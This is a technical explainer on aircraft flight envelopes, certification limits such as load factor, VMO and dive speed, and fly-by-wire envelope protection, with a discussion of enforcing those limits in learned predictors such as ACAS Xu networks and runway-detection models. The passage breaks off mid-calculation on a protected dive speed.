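# Certified flight envelopes and how to enforce them in learned predictors

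## Flight envelopes, automation and learned predictors

A flight envelope is the set of speeds, loads, altitudes and other conditions in which an aircraft can fly, or is approved to fly. Aviation authorities fix the approved set in advance, and pilots, autopilots and flight-control computers work to stay inside it. Engineers now also fit models to aviation data and use them for jobs that hand-written software does badly or very inefficiently, such as finding a runway in a camera image or forecasting where traffic will go. Such a model contains no statement of the aircraft's limits unless somebody adds one. Adding one and checking whether it worked requires some knowledge of aircraft certification, control theory and machine learning, and a little flight mechanics.

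### Lift, stall and load factor

A wing makes lift by moving through air. The amount is

L = ½ ρ V² S C_L

where ρ is the density of the air, V the speed through it, S the wing area and C_L the lift coefficient, a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle of attack. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing's chord line (roughly, the straight line from its front edge to its back edge) and the oncoming air. It differs from the angle of the nose above the horizon: an aircraft can hold its nose level, sink, and have a large angle of attack. Speed enters as a square, so at the same angle and density an aircraft at 200 knots has four times the lift it has at 100.

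Raising the angle of attack raises C_L up to a critical angle. Beyond that angle, the smooth flow breaks away from the wing's upper surface and the wing stalls. *Aerodynamics of Flight*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handbook for pilots, plots C_L for a sample wing section, where it peaks at 20 degrees and then drops fast. According to the FAA's *Airplane Flying Handbook*, stalls relate directly to angle of attack and not to airspeed. Pilots still quote stall speeds because lift has to equal weight in steady level flight, so a slower aircraft needs a larger angle of attack. The stall speed is the speed at which the aircraft needs the critical angle.

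The load factor, n, is lift divided by weight, in units of g. It is 1 in steady level flight. In a level turn the bank tilts the lift sideways, and the vertical part that remains, L cos φ for a bank angle φ, must still carry the whole weight. So

n = L / W = 1 / cos φ

At 60 degrees of bank the cosine is one half and n is 2, so the wing carries twice the aircraft's weight. The value of n rises slowly at first and then very steeply: it is 1.15 at 30 degrees and 5.76 at 80 degrees. Pulling out of a dive also increases n. Embry-Riddle's *Flight Maneuvers & Gusts*, a university textbook chapter, derives n = 1 + V²/(gR) for the bottom of a pull-up of radius R, which gives about 2 g for an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second on an arc with a radius of four kilometres.

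Stall speed also increases with the square root of the load factor. In one FAA example, a 550,000-pound jet transport stalls at about 152 knots in level flight and at 215 knots in a level 60-degree turn. At a steady 190 knots, the same aircraft is well above its stall speed with its wings level, but it stalls if the pilot banks much past 50 degrees while holding altitude. Separate limits for each quantity therefore cannot describe the envelope, because the safe range of one depends on the values of the others.

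### Airspeed, Mach number and altitude

The 152 knots above is a calibrated airspeed, which instruments derive from the pressure of the oncoming air, so it tracks lift. True airspeed is the aircraft's speed through the air. The two are equal at sea level, but the difference between them grows with altitude as the air thins. At 38,000 feet the jet transport still stalls at roughly 152 knots calibrated, but its true airspeed is then about 287 knots. A program that used one in place of the other would misplace the stall by 135 knots.

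Mach number is true airspeed divided by the local speed of sound. Sound travels more slowly in colder air, so on a standard day its speed falls from 661 knots at sea level to 574 knots at 40,000 feet. Air speeds up as it passes over a wing, so it can reach the speed of sound there while the aircraft is flying well below that speed. Shock waves then form, which can separate the flow, shake the airframe and make the controls less effective.

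Jets have two maximum operating speeds, VMO in knots and MMO as a Mach number, and the lower of the two at a given height applies. The FAA gives the example of an early civilian jet whose VMO of 306 knots applied up to about 31,000 feet. Above that, its MMO of 0.82 applied, and by 38,000 feet Mach 0.82 equalled only 261 knots. As the jet climbs further, the Mach limit in knots keeps falling towards the stall speed. At the height where they meet, which pilots call "coffin corner", the jet can neither slow down without stalling nor speed up without exceeding the Mach limit.

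### The physical envelope and the certified one

Stall, structural strength, engine power and the effects of high Mach number bound the physical envelope, outside which the aircraft cannot fly or will break. The boundary is hard to determine because it shifts with weight and air density, and looking for it with passengers aboard would be unsafe. The certified envelope lies inside the physical one. Its boundaries, the certified limits, are definite values that a pilot can read off an instrument or a program can compare with a measurement.

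An aircraft can exceed its maximum operating speed by accident, for example when it meets a gust or when the crew is slow to notice the speed building in a descent. Its operating limits, VMO and MMO, are therefore set below the design dive speed, a higher speed that engineers use for structural calculations. The US rule, *Maximum operating limit speed* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a margin large enough to make exceeding the dive speed by accident highly improbable. It also prohibits pilots from deliberately exceeding VMO or MMO in climb, cruise or descent, except in authorised flight tests and training. A separate margin applies to loads. The structure must carry the highest load expected in service without damage, and 1.5 times that load without failure, though it may bend. An airliner with a limit of 2.5 g must therefore hold together at 3.75 g.

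A pilot may not notice crossing a certified limit. In an article on jet airspeed limits, AOPA, the US pilots' association, explains that Mach effects set in gradually. At a few hundredths above MMO, the control margins are still intact, though the handling is a little less predictable. This makes the limit hard to learn from flight data, because the air behaves much the same on both sides of it and the records reflect it at best indirectly, in that few flights go near it.

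Type certification makes the limits official. It approves the design of an aircraft model rather than a single airframe. The manufacturer has to show that the design meets airworthiness rules, which for large aeroplanes are Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations in the United States and the closely related CS-25 in Europe. It does this with calculations, ground tests that load a complete airframe in a rig, and flight tests. The authority then issues a type certificate, which records the main limits, and the approved flight manual gives them to the crew. Later changes to the design go back through the authority. The FAA applies this to AI in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024), stating that an aircraft with a standard airworthiness certificate must be certified again before it can incorporate any AI.

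### What a learned predictor is

The simplest way to forecast an aircraft's position is to assume that its velocity stays constant. Its predicted position t seconds from now is then its last position plus t times its last velocity. The person who wrote this formula can explain each term and work out that the forecast will fail whenever the aircraft turns or changes speed.

A learned predictor is a model, fitted to data, that outputs a future state, a quantity or a recommended command. It is usually a neural network, which is a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training algorithm runs the network on examples, measures the error in its outputs with a loss function, and adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the loss. Engineers choose the data, the loss function and the general structure of the network, but the algorithm sets the final parameters,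 and nobody can identify which of them handle a particular maneuver, such as a left turn.

The FAA describes trained networks as "learned, rather than designed". In ordinary avionics, engineers can trace each piece of software back to something the aircraft is required to do, but they can't trace a trained network this way. The FAA separates "learned" AI, whose parameters stay frozen in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing as it operates. Engineers can at least test a frozen network in a laboratory before anyone flies with it, because it is a fixed function. The FAA regards learning AI as a matter for research.

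**Forecasting trajectories.** FlowATC takes about two minutes of an aircraft's positions and velocities and generates possible paths for the next two minutes. Petit, Torun and colleagues (2026) trained it on 1.15 million stretches of flight from twelve days over the San Francisco Bay Area and compared it with the constant-velocity formula. On average, the formula missed by 1,344 metres, a single path from a version with 1.5 million parameters missed by 1,314, and one from a version with 20.7 million missed by 903. The smaller version's error fell to about 390 metres when it generated twenty paths and only the closest was scored, but nobody can tell which path is closest until the aircraft has flown.

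The twenty paths are still useful because an aircraft's track does not show whether the controller is about to turn it left or send it straight on. A network trained on squared error to predict a single path tends towards the average of the two, which may be a path no aircraft would fly. Coarser forecasting is already in use in control rooms. Santurbano, presenting the work of EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre, describes its traffic-prediction tool as the first use of machine learning in air traffic management.

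ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers built a table that scores five options (carry on, or turn left or right, weakly or strongly) for millions of possible encounters with another aircraft. Even after heavy thinning, the table took more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified avionics. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained a 2.4-megabyte network to reproduce the scores. With a loss that penalised changes in the ranking of the options, the network chose the same option as the table in 90 to 94 per cent of the states where a turn had the best score in the table, compared with 72 to 74 per cent with ordinary squared error. In simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency.

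Later results, reported by Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, are less encouraging. They tested five networks from a widely used set of 45 small ones. The networks agreed with the table on 92 to 99 per cent of states where no manoeuvre was necessary, but on only 57 to 70 per cent of states where one was. The 2018 percentages came from a different network, so the two sets of figures do not contradict each other. Because most encounters need no action, an overall average would have hidden the weakness in states that require a manoeuvre. Boniol and colleagues offer an alternative that involves no learning, a compressed diagram that returns exactly the table's advisory for every state.

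**Estimating position from camera images.** *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma et al., 2026) describes a system that Airbus researchers are developing to locate an aircraft on approach from camera images of the runway. A neural network finds the runway's corners in the image. Their real-world coordinates are on record, so the aircraft's position can be calculated geometrically, and a navigation filter combines it with readings from other sensors. The network must also output how uncertain each corner's location is, because the filter relies too heavily on an inaccurate position if its stated error is small.

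When the aircraft is close to the ground, the near corners of the runway leave the camera's view. Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn (2026), in *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, therefore trained a network to find the runway's edges as well, using 6,730 real images from 95 airports and testing it at airports it had not been trained on. They measured accuracy in the image and left the effect on the position estimate for later. Most work in this field relies on proprietary data or a single simulator, according to the survey of earlier studies in *LARD 2.0* (2026), so outsiders have trouble checking it. The camera system estimates where the aircraft is now, but it is still a predictor in the machine learning sense, which covers any model that infers a quantity from its inputs, whether or not that quantity lies in the future.

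**Proposing commands.** Christien and Zeghal, researchers at EUROCONTROL, have investigated a model that learns from how air traffic controllers have resolved conflicts between aircraft. When two flights would come too close, the model proposes a new trajectory to a controller, not to the aircraft. They chose to imitate controllers partly so that controllers would find the proposals acceptable. The work was at an early stage when they described it.

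### Predictions and commands

A prediction describes what will happen. A command changes it. The difference decides what it means for a model to respect a limit.

Certified limits apply to a model's commands, but its predictions have to obey only physical limits and may cross a certified limit whenever the aircraft is going to cross it. If a model correctly forecasts that a descending aircraft will pass VMO in twenty seconds, that forecast is a valuable warning, and a rule that capped every output at VMO would erase it. If a model recommends a pitch command that would take the aircraft past VMO, the command is wrong and should be blocked or changed. A forecast of 3 g at 200 knots for the jet transport above is false because its wing stalls at about 1.7 g at that speed.

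Forecasts and commands also need different tests. A forecast can be compared with a recording of what the aircraft did next. A command changes what the aircraft does next, so engineers can't learn its outcome from old recordings and need simulation or flight tests. Julian and colleagues had to simulate millions of encounters.

In a real system, a prediction easily becomes a command. The ACAS Xu network outputs five scores, each an estimate of how well an option would turn out, and they become a command when the software picks the highest. A camera-based position is only an estimate until an autopilot steers by it. Some projects keep a person between the prediction and the command. CORDIS's *Integrating predictive AI into air traffic management workflows* describes one such project, SafeOps, which looked for the best way to bring machine predictions into the work of human operators. Whether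 an output counts as a prediction or a command depends on what receives it, so the same trained network may need different safeguards in different installations.

### The order of the work

To make a learned predictor respect certified limits, an engineering team first finds those limits in the airworthiness rules and the aircraft's own approval. It also looks at the envelope protection, the conventional flight-control software that already stops the pilot from exceeding some of them. The team then writes each limit as a formula that a program can evaluate, and states the conditions in which the model may be used. Next it trains the model, building the limits into the training or the model's structure. Before flight, the team checks the model across the stated conditions. In flight, separate software checks each output and corrects any command that would take the aircraft past a limit. If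 a late step fails, the team usually has to go back several steps, often to the stated conditions, which it may have to narrow.

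## How certification sets the limits

The airworthiness rules set minimum strengths, minimum speed margins and some test manoeuvres, but not an aircraft's complete envelope. The manufacturer chooses design values that satisfy the rules, then uses those values to derive the limits that pilots fly by.

This example uses an invented jet roughly the size of a single-aisle airliner. It has a maximum take-off mass of 60,000 kilograms, a wing area of 120 square metres, a maximum lift coefficient of 1.5 with its flaps retracted, and a VMO of 350 knots. The rules state design speeds in equivalent airspeed, which is the sea-level speed that would give the same ½ρV², and therefore nearly the same air loads. The calculations use sea-level air, where true, calibrated and equivalent airspeed are equal.

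### The V-n diagram, edge by edge

The V-n diagram plots load factor against airspeed. Section 25.333 of the US rules, published online in eCFR's *Part 25—Airworthiness Standards*, requires the airplane's structure to be strong enough at every combination of airspeed and load factor on or inside the diagram's boundary.

The left edge is the stall. If the wing is at its maximum lift coefficient, the load factor it can produce at speed V is

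n = ½ ρ V² S C_Lmax / W = (V / V_S)²

where V_S is the stall speed at 1 g. The example jet weighs about 588,000 newtons, so

V_S = √(2W / (ρ S C_Lmax)) = √(2 × 588,000 / (1.225 × 120 × 1.5)) ≈ 73 m/s

which is 142 knots. The edge curves upwards from there, through 2 g at 201 knots to 2.5 g at 225. Above the curve the wing stalls, whatever the pilot does with the controls.

The top edge is a strength that the designers have to provide. Section 25.337 gives the smallest positive limit load factor that a large aeroplane may have:

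n = 2.1 + 24,000 / (W + 10,000)

Here W is the design maximum take-off weight in pounds. The value may not be less than 2.5 and need not be more than 3.8. A 20,000-pound business jet needs 2.9. The formula's result falls to 2.5 at 50,000 pounds, so all heavier aeroplanes have the same minimum, and it reaches 3.8 only at about 4,100 pounds, far below the weight of any airliner. For the example jet, which weighs about 132,000 pounds, the formula gives 2.27, so the minimum of 2.5 applies. Because W is a fixed design weight, the limit does not change as the jet burns fuel.

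The US text applies the formula at speeds up to "Vn", which is not among the design airspeeds in section 25.335. The European version, in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *CS 25.331 Symmetric manoeuvring conditions* and the paragraphs that follow it, uses VD instead. "Vn" almost certainly refers to VD too, since the negative limit in the US rule also extends to VD.

The bottom edge covers negative load factors, which occur when the wing pushes the aircraft down, for example when the pilot pushes the controls hard forward. The structure must withstand at least −1 g at speeds up to VC, the design cruising speed, and the requirement then shrinks linearly to zero at VD. The wing also stalls in this direction at low speed. Airliner wings are curved to favour upward lift, so suppose the example jet's minimum lift coefficient is −1.0. It then cannot reach −1 g below 174 knots.

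VD, the design dive speed, is the right edge of the envelope. For the example jet, VC is 350 knots, the same as VMO, and VD is 400 knots, which comes from a dive calculation explained below.

| Airspeed (knots) | Highest load factor | Set by | Lowest load factor | Set by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 142 | 1.0 | stall | −0.7 | stall |
| 174 | 1.5 | stall | −1.0 | stall and structure |
| 200 | 2.0 | stall | −1.0 | structure |
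| 225 | 2.5 | stall and structure | −1.0 | structure |
| 350 (VC, VMO) | 2.5 | structure | −1.0 | structure |
| 375 | 2.5 | structure | −0.5 | structure |
| 400 (VD) | 2.5 | structure | 0 | structure |

The rows above 350 knots matter for the strength of the airframe, but pilots may not go there deliberately.

The stall curve meets the structural limit at 225 knots. The design manoeuvring speed, VA, may not be less than this speed unless VC is lower. Below 225 knots, a pilot who pulls the controls fully back will stall the wing before overloading it. Embry-Riddle cautions that this protection applies to control inputs but not to every gust.

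The diagram also assumes a symmetrical manoeuvre, with both wings loaded equally. For rolling, Part 25 combines large aileron deflections with load factors of zero and two-thirds of the positive limit (1.67 g for the example jet). A full-aileron roll at 2.4 g would therefore be inside the V-n diagram but beyond the rolling case the rule requires. The rudder has separate conditions, which since 2022 have included, for aircraft with a powered rudder, a full pedal input followed by three full reversals. A program that checks only airspeed and load factor would miss manoeuvres that exceed these rolling and rudder conditions.

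### Limit load, ultimate load and the factor of safety

Limit load is the load at the boundary of the diagram or in another condition the rules prescribe, and the structure must carry it undamaged. Ultimate load is 1.5 times limit load, and Section 25.305 requires the structure to hold it for at least three seconds. The example jet's lift would support 150 tonnes at limit load (2.5 g) and 225 tonnes at ultimate load (3.75 g).

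*The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, a history and guide by NASA engineers Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, traces the 1.5 factor of safety to the US Air Corps. The Air Corps adopted it in 1930, at first for tail loads, and made it a formal design requirement in 1934. Nobody derived it from first principles, and part of the justification was that aircraft with about that much margin were already flying safely.

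According to Zipay and colleagues, the factor covers accidental loads above the limit, the extra bending those loads cause, and parts that are within tolerance but thinner than assumed in the stress analysis. It does not cover mistakes in the analysis, bad design, variation in material strength or faulty manufacture. They wrote the paper because they kept meeting engineers who thought the factor covered these too.

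Software that issues commands should treat 2.5 g as the limit and leave the margin between 2.5 g and 3.75 g unused. Some aircraft have survived loads far beyond the limit. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747SP fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes and reached as much as 5 g before the crew recovered. But Zipay and colleagues also list seven airliners that broke up in flight under excessive loads between 1963 and 1991, six of them in storms or severe turbulence. The list can't give the odds of surviving 3 g, but it does show that weather alone can use up the whole margin, and nobody on board knows how much of that margin the thinner parts have already taken. Even an aircraft that exceeds the limit and lands normally needs an inspection before it flies again, because it may have minor damage such as buckled skin panels.

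### How the dive speed leads to VMO

VD has to be high enough that an aircraft cruising at VC will not reach it by accident. Section 25.335 gives the manufacturer two ways to show this. The easy way is to make VC no more than 0.8 times VD. With VC at 350 knots, VD would have to be at least 437.5 knots.

The other way is to calculate what happens in an upset. The aircraft starts in steady flight at VC. Something pushes it onto a flight path 7.5 degrees below the original one, it stays on that path for 20 seconds, and the pilot then pulls up at 1.5 g. (The 7.5 degrees is the angle of the path, not of the nose.) The pilot may reduce power and use drag devices such as airbrakes only once the pull-up begins. A rough version of the calculation assumes that thrust keeps balancing drag during the dive, so that only gravity speeds the aircraft up:

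ΔV = g sin 7.5° × 20 s = 9.81 × 0.1305 × 20 ≈ 26 m/s ≈ 50 knots

Drag increases with speed, so the real gain would be a little smaller, and 400 knots is a reasonable VD for the example jet. The jet also loses about 500 metres of height in the dive, so it could not start at sea level. A real applicant would use proper aerodynamic data and repeat the calculation at other altitudes.

The margin must also cover gusts, jet streams, instrument errors and small differences between airframes. If these require a larger margin than the dive does, the larger one applies. EASA's guidance on the rule includes a nearly head-on gust of 50 feet per second at altitudes up to 20,000 feet. That is 30 knots, so on its own it would not change the example jet's VD. The guidance also includes cases of strong wind shear, where the pilot may start to recover three seconds after the overspeed warning. At altitudes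 where the Mach number is the limit, the margin must be at least Mach 0.07, though a manufacturer can reduce this to as little as 0.05 with a suitable analysis.

Air loads grow with the square of speed, so a dive speed (VD) of 437.5 knots means about 20 per cent more dynamic pressure than one of 400 knots. Airbus' *Tuning of High Speed Protections* (2023), a note on flight testing, explains that lowering VD for a given VMO reduces the loads and saves significant weight. It also explains that the manufacturer must show that the aircraft is controllable and free of structural trouble up to VD, and in particular free of flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can destroy a wing or tail.

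On Airbus aircraft, VD is about 35 knots above VMO and MD is usually 0.07 above MMO, according to *Control your speed… in cruise*, an article in Airbus's safety magazine, *Safety First*. The 35-knot margin is smaller than the example jet needs because Airbus aircraft have software that resists overspeed, and authorities calculate the dive differently for such aircraft. In the United States, they do this through special conditions, which are rules written for one model.

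VMO is set last. Under section 25.1505, it must not exceed VC (the European text is in EASA's *CS 25.1503 Airspeed limitations* and the paragraphs after it). It must also be below VD by at least the margin from the dive calculation, or by a larger margin if flight tests show that one is necessary. The example jet's VMO of 350 knots is therefore as high as its design permits. To raise it to 360 knots, the manufacturer would have to raise VC, and probably VD, and show that the structure could take the extra load.

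EASA's *CS 25.251 Vibration and buffeting* and the paragraphs that follow it describe those flight tests. Test pilots start at cruising speeds up to VMO and reproduce accidental speed increases caused by a gust, a knock on the controls, passengers walking about, or levelling off late after a climb. After the overspeed warning and an allowance for a pilot's reaction time, they must return to VMO without exceptional strength or skill. The aircraft must not exceed its dive speed on the way, or shake so much that the pilot cannot read the instruments.

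How dangerous it is to exceed VMO depends on altitude. Airbus describes an aircraft just beyond VMO or MMO as far from a danger zone, but the advice to pilots in Safety First is more guarded. At high altitude, an aircraft can hardly reach MD except in a steep dive at full thrust, and a slight, brief excursion past MMO is not an immediate hazard. At lower altitudes, the engines have more thrust to spare and Mach effects add less drag, so the aircraft can reach VD, and exceeding VMO by a large amount threatens the structure. The change occurs at the crossover altitude, usually between 25,000 and 30,000 feet. Exceeding the limit by 20 knots is therefore more dangerous at some altitudes than at others, although the breach of the certified limit is the same.

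### Gusts, buffet and altitude

An upward gust raises the wing's angle of attack and produces lift that the pilot did not ask for. Embry-Riddle derives the resulting load factor as

n = 1 + ½ ρ V a w / (W / S)

where w is the speed of the gust and a is the slope of the lift curve, the amount by which the lift coefficient rises per radian of angle of attack. The current US rule uses a reference gust of 56 feet per second at sea level for speeds up to VC, and half of that at VD. With a slope of 5, a typical value, a gust of 56 feet per second takes the example jet to about 2.9 g at 350 knots. That is more than the 2.5 g at the top of the V-n diagram.

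The formula exaggerates, because it treats the gust as a wall that the aircraft hits all at once. The rule has the gust build up over a distance of between 30 and 350 feet and requires an analysis of how the whole flexible structure responds, which usually gives a lower figure. Even so, a gust can load some parts more heavily than any permitted manoeuvre, and the structure has to be strong enough for both. (Older gust speeds of 66, 50 and 25 feet per second are still in circulation. Embry-Riddle prints them, with a warning that they are for teaching.)

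A gust jolts a lighter aircraft more because it adds the same lift but has less mass to accelerate. At 45,000 kilograms, the same formula puts the example jet at 3.6 g. Pilots slow down in turbulence because the jolt grows in proportion to airspeed. The European rules require a recommended rough-air speed. At altitudes where VMO is not a Mach limit, this speed must normally be more than 35 knots below VMO, which means under 315 knots for the example jet.

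At high altitude, the wing starts to shake before it fully stalls. This shaking, called buffet, begins at a lower load factor as the air thins. For aircraft that fly above 25,000 feet or have an MD above 0.6, manufacturers must find the load factor at which buffet begins for the whole range of speeds, weights and altitudes. EASA accepts a ceiling set at the greatest altitude at which the aircraft can pull an extra 0.3 g, for a load factor of 1.3, without buffet. That load factor corresponds to a level turn at about 40 degrees of bank, so an aircraft at the ceiling can still make an ordinary turn in smooth air.

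Thrust or certification can limit altitude before buffet does. Engines lose thrust as the air thins, and the authority approves a maximum altitude that also takes account of the structure and equipment. The recommended maximum that an Airbus flight computer displays is the lowest of the thrust, buffet and certified ceilings. Safety First reports that on nearly all aircraft models, the buffet ceiling is not the lowest of the three.

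### Weight, balance and flaps

The example jet's stall speeds of 142 knots in level flight and 225 knots at 2.5 g are correct only at 60,000 kilograms, because stall speed varies with the square root of weight. At 45,000 kilograms, they fall to 123 and 194 knots. This moves the left edge of the diagram by up to 30 knots but doesn't change the top edge. A program that stored 225 knots as a constant would be wrong soon after take-off, and the error would grow as the jet burned fuel.

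Certification also fixes a permitted range for the centre of gravity. If it is too far forward, the tail has to push down harder and may be unable to raise the nose, and if it is too far back, the aircraft becomes unstable. The location of the fuel matters as well, because fuel in the wings pulls down where lift pushes up and so reduces the load on the wing structure. Part 25 therefore includes a case with no fuel in the wings, for which it accepts a manoeuvring load factor of 2.25 if the manufacturer has defined a small fuel reserve.

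Extending the flaps changes several limits at once. The stall speed falls, but the structure has to withstand only 2.0 g at the flap speeds used for take-off, approach and landing. Each flap position also has a maximum speed, because the flaps and their mechanisms are weaker than the wing. The design speed with landing flaps must be at least 1.8 times the stall speed in that configuration at maximum landing weight. If the example jet is flying at 2.2 g and the pilot lowers the flaps, it then exceeds its load limit even though its motion has not changed.

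### From design values to the flight manual

Under the certification rules, the operating limit given to pilots may be stricter than the design value but not looser. In EASA's rules, the operating manoeuvring speed may not exceed the design manoeuvring speed, VA, the flap speed may not exceed the design flap speed, and the load factor limits may not exceed those of the V-n diagram. The permitted weights, the centre of gravity range, and the extremes of altitude and air temperature also become operating limits. Where a speed limit depends on weight, altitude or Mach number, EASA requires a value for each critical combination.

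CustomsMobile's *§ 25.1583* reproduces the US rule on what an approved flight manual must contain. The manual must include VMO and MMO and the ban on deliberately exceeding them. If a speed limit is based on Mach effects, the manual must also include that reason, the symptoms, the aircraft's probable behaviour and the recovery procedure. For the limits of a particular aircraft, its manual and type certificate are a better starting point than Part 25, which gives only the minimum that the manufacturer had to meet.

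Some limits in daily use do not come from the aircraft's certification. RotatePilot's *14 CFR 91.117 — Aircraft Speed* quotes the US rule that limits aircraft to 250 knots below 10,000 feet unless the authority permits more. The example jet could safely fly 100 knots faster there. Some jets also have a lower VMO below 8,000 feet, as AOPA notes, but that limit is part of the aircraft's certification.

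| Limit | Kind | Example jet at sea level | Changes with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stall | physics | 142 knots at 1 g | weight, load factor, flaps, altitude |
| Load factor | structural design choice, with a legal minimum | 2.5 g | flaps |
| VD | structural design choice, with a minimum margin | 400 knots | altitude, where MD takes over |
| VMO | operating limit derived from VC and VD | 350 knots | altitude, where MMO takes over |
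| Speed below 10,000 feet | US traffic rule | 250 knots | altitude, permission |

The kind of limit determines who can change it. An air traffic rule can have exceptions on a given day. A manufacturer can raise a structural limit by strengthening the aircraft and certifying the change. Nobody can grant an exception to the stall, though a different flap setting changes the speed at which it happens.

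Section 25.337 also lets a manufacturer design for less than 2.5 g if features of the aircraft make it impossible to exceed the lower value in flight. Under EASA's guidance on calculating manoeuvre loads, limits in the flight-control software count as such a feature if the manufacturer can substantiate them.

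## How fly-by-wire software enforces the limits

Airliners have carried envelope protection software since the Airbus A320 entered service in 1988. Engineers write the limits by hand, and nothing in the software is learned from data. It is the nearest certified precedent for enforcing an envelope by computer, and its long service record includes some failures.

In an older aircraft, cables and rods connect the pilot's controls to the control surfaces. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends an electrical signal to computers, which combine it with sensor readings using a formula called a control law and move the surfaces. According to the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2006) for the Airbus A380, pulling or pushing the stick requests a load factor, and moving it sideways requests a rate of roll. When the pilot lets go, the aircraft trims itself and holds its new flight path. Because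 the request is a number in the computer, the software can compare it with a limit and reduce it if it exceeds that limit.

### What the software limits

The load factor limit on the A380 is always active, including in some degraded modes, and the pilot cannot override it. Accelerometers measure the load factor, and the software will not command more than the structure's limit, however far back the pilot pulls the stick. The software restricts only the pilot's commands, so a gust can still push the load factor past the limit.

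The FAA was more concerned that the software might restrict the pilot too much. Its conditions require the limiter to allow at least 2.5 g with the flaps retracted and 2.0 g with them extended, but they set no maximum and don't require a limiter at all. In much of a conventional aircraft's envelope, the pilot can pull harder than the structure is designed for, and some pilots had come to rely on this to recover from upsets or avoid collisions. Airbus replied that, according to its own research, pilots rarely, if ever, pull that hard to avoid a collision, and other protections would have prevented most, if not all, of the recorded upsets in which pilots exceeded the limit load. The argument is reasonable, but Airbus wanted the limiter, and its findings leave room for a few exceptions. Other manufacturers have since adopted full-time limiters, including Dassault, whose Falcon 6X is the subject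 of the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Special Conditions*.

At low speed, a limit on angle of attack takes effect first. Small vanes on the fuselage measure the angle, and the software keeps it below the stall angle even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. At 200 knots, the example jet stalls at 2.0 g, so its pilot could pull slightly less than that and would not reach the 2.5 g limit. Together, the two limits follow the left and top edges of the V-n diagram. A related function, alpha-floor, automatically increases engine thrust when the angle of attack passes a set value.

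The speed limit is softer, because the pilot can exceed VMO by continuing to push the stick forward. On the Airbus A350, according to the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2014), the software starts to raise the nose at 10 knots above VMO, or Mach 0.02 above MMO, and acts earlier if the aircraft is accelerating quickly. The speed settles 10 knots below VD if the pilot holds the stick fully forward, and drops below VMO if the pilot releases it. With the same settings, the example jet's nose would start to rise at 360 knots and its speed would settle at 390. The FAA also requires that the limiter not interfere at speeds up to the overspeed warning.

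Raising the nose to lose speed also makes the aircraft climb. A public commenter on the A350 conditions worried that in wind shear this climb could take the aircraft out of its assigned altitude in airspace with reduced vertical separation. The FAA replied that other regulations cover the system's intended function and its failures.

The A380's software limits pitch and bank using attitude measurements from gyroscopes. It keeps the nose between 30 degrees above the horizon and 15 below, and the bank within 67 degrees. A level turn at 67 degrees requires 1/cos 67°, or 2.56 g, so this is about as steeply as the aircraft can bank and still hold its altitude within the load factor limit. Beyond 33 degrees of bank, the aircraft tends to roll back towards level unless the pilot holds the stick over. Above VMO, full sideways stick gives only 45 degrees. Under the FAA's conditions, the pilot must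 be able to reach 65 degrees in an emergency.

All the protections must also take effect smoothly, and they must not work against each other when several act at once. If the aircraft is already outside the protected range, for example after an upset, the software must not hinder its recovery. A limiter designed only for states inside the envelope could easily fail this requirement. The FAA had left it out of its draft by mistake and restored it after Boeing pointed out the omission.

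### Why the rules needed special conditions

Part 25 is written for aircraft whose pilots feel a change of speed through the controls. On a conventional aircraft, the pilot has to push to fly faster than the trimmed speed and pull to fly slower. The A380's control law removes those forces in normal flight, so the aircraft can't comply with the rules that require them. The rules also require stall demonstrations, which a pilot can't perform in an aircraft whose control law prevents stalls.

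When existing standards don't cover a design feature, the FAA sets special conditions that it considers as safe as the ordinary requirements. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2024) for the Airbus A321neo XLR explain that the existing standards suit simpler protections, such as stick shakers, which vibrate the controls to warn of a stall, and stick pushers, which move them forward. For the XLR, Airbus must show that no pilot manoeuvre can stall the aircraft, and that it is protected from stalling in gusts and wind shear at low speed. Airbus must also verify the protection in icing conditions, because ice lowers the angle at which a wing stalls.

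In the tests, pilots pull the stick fully back in straight flight and in 30-degree banked turns. They first slow by no more than one knot per second, then repeat the test while slowing faster. With ice on the aircraft, the fastest required rate is two knots per second. Boeing asked for three, the rate required for the A350, which has the same kind of protection, but the FAA kept two because it had already certified an earlier A321 with a similar system at that rate.

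Europe's CS-25 rules have included criteria for high-speed protection since Amendment 13, according to *FTHWG Topic 31 VDF/MDF vs. VD/MD* (2020), a report by the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee, the industry panel that advises the FAA. The FAA was still writing special conditions for high-speed protection in 2025.

### A dive speed that depends on the software

The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2025) for the Gulfstream G400, a business jet, let the manufacturer use a smaller margin between VC and VD because the aircraft has speed protection. The ordinary rule bases that margin on a 20-second dive at 7.5 degrees below the original flight path. The G400 cannot fly that dive because its software limits how far the pilot can push the nose down above VC. The special conditions replace it with two other dives and set VD to the higher of the two resulting speeds.

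The first keeps the 7.5-degree upset but assumes that the software is working. The pilot pushes the stick forward, all the way if necessary, to try to hold the steeper path. The 20 seconds start when the aircraft reaches that path or the stick reaches its stop, whichever happens first, because the software may never let the aircraft get there.

Suppose the example jet has software that starts raising the nose at 360 knots and brings the aircraft level over the next ten seconds. As before, assume that thrust balances drag. The jet takes four seconds to accelerate from 350 to 360 knots. While it levels out, its average slope is about half of the original one, so it gains

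½ × 9.81 × sin 7.5° × 10 s ≈ 6.4 m/s ≈ 12 knots

and its speed peaks at about 372 knots, compared with 400 without the software.

The second dive is steeper and shorter. The aircraft accelerates through VC on a path 15 degrees below the original, or at the steepest nose-down attitude the software permits if that is less. The pilot may start to recover three seconds after the overspeed warning, with a pull-up at 1.5 g, and may reduce power at the same time. If the example jet's warning sounds at 355 knots, the speed when recovery begins is

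355 + 3 s × (9.81 × sin 15°) ≈ 355 + 15 = 370 knots

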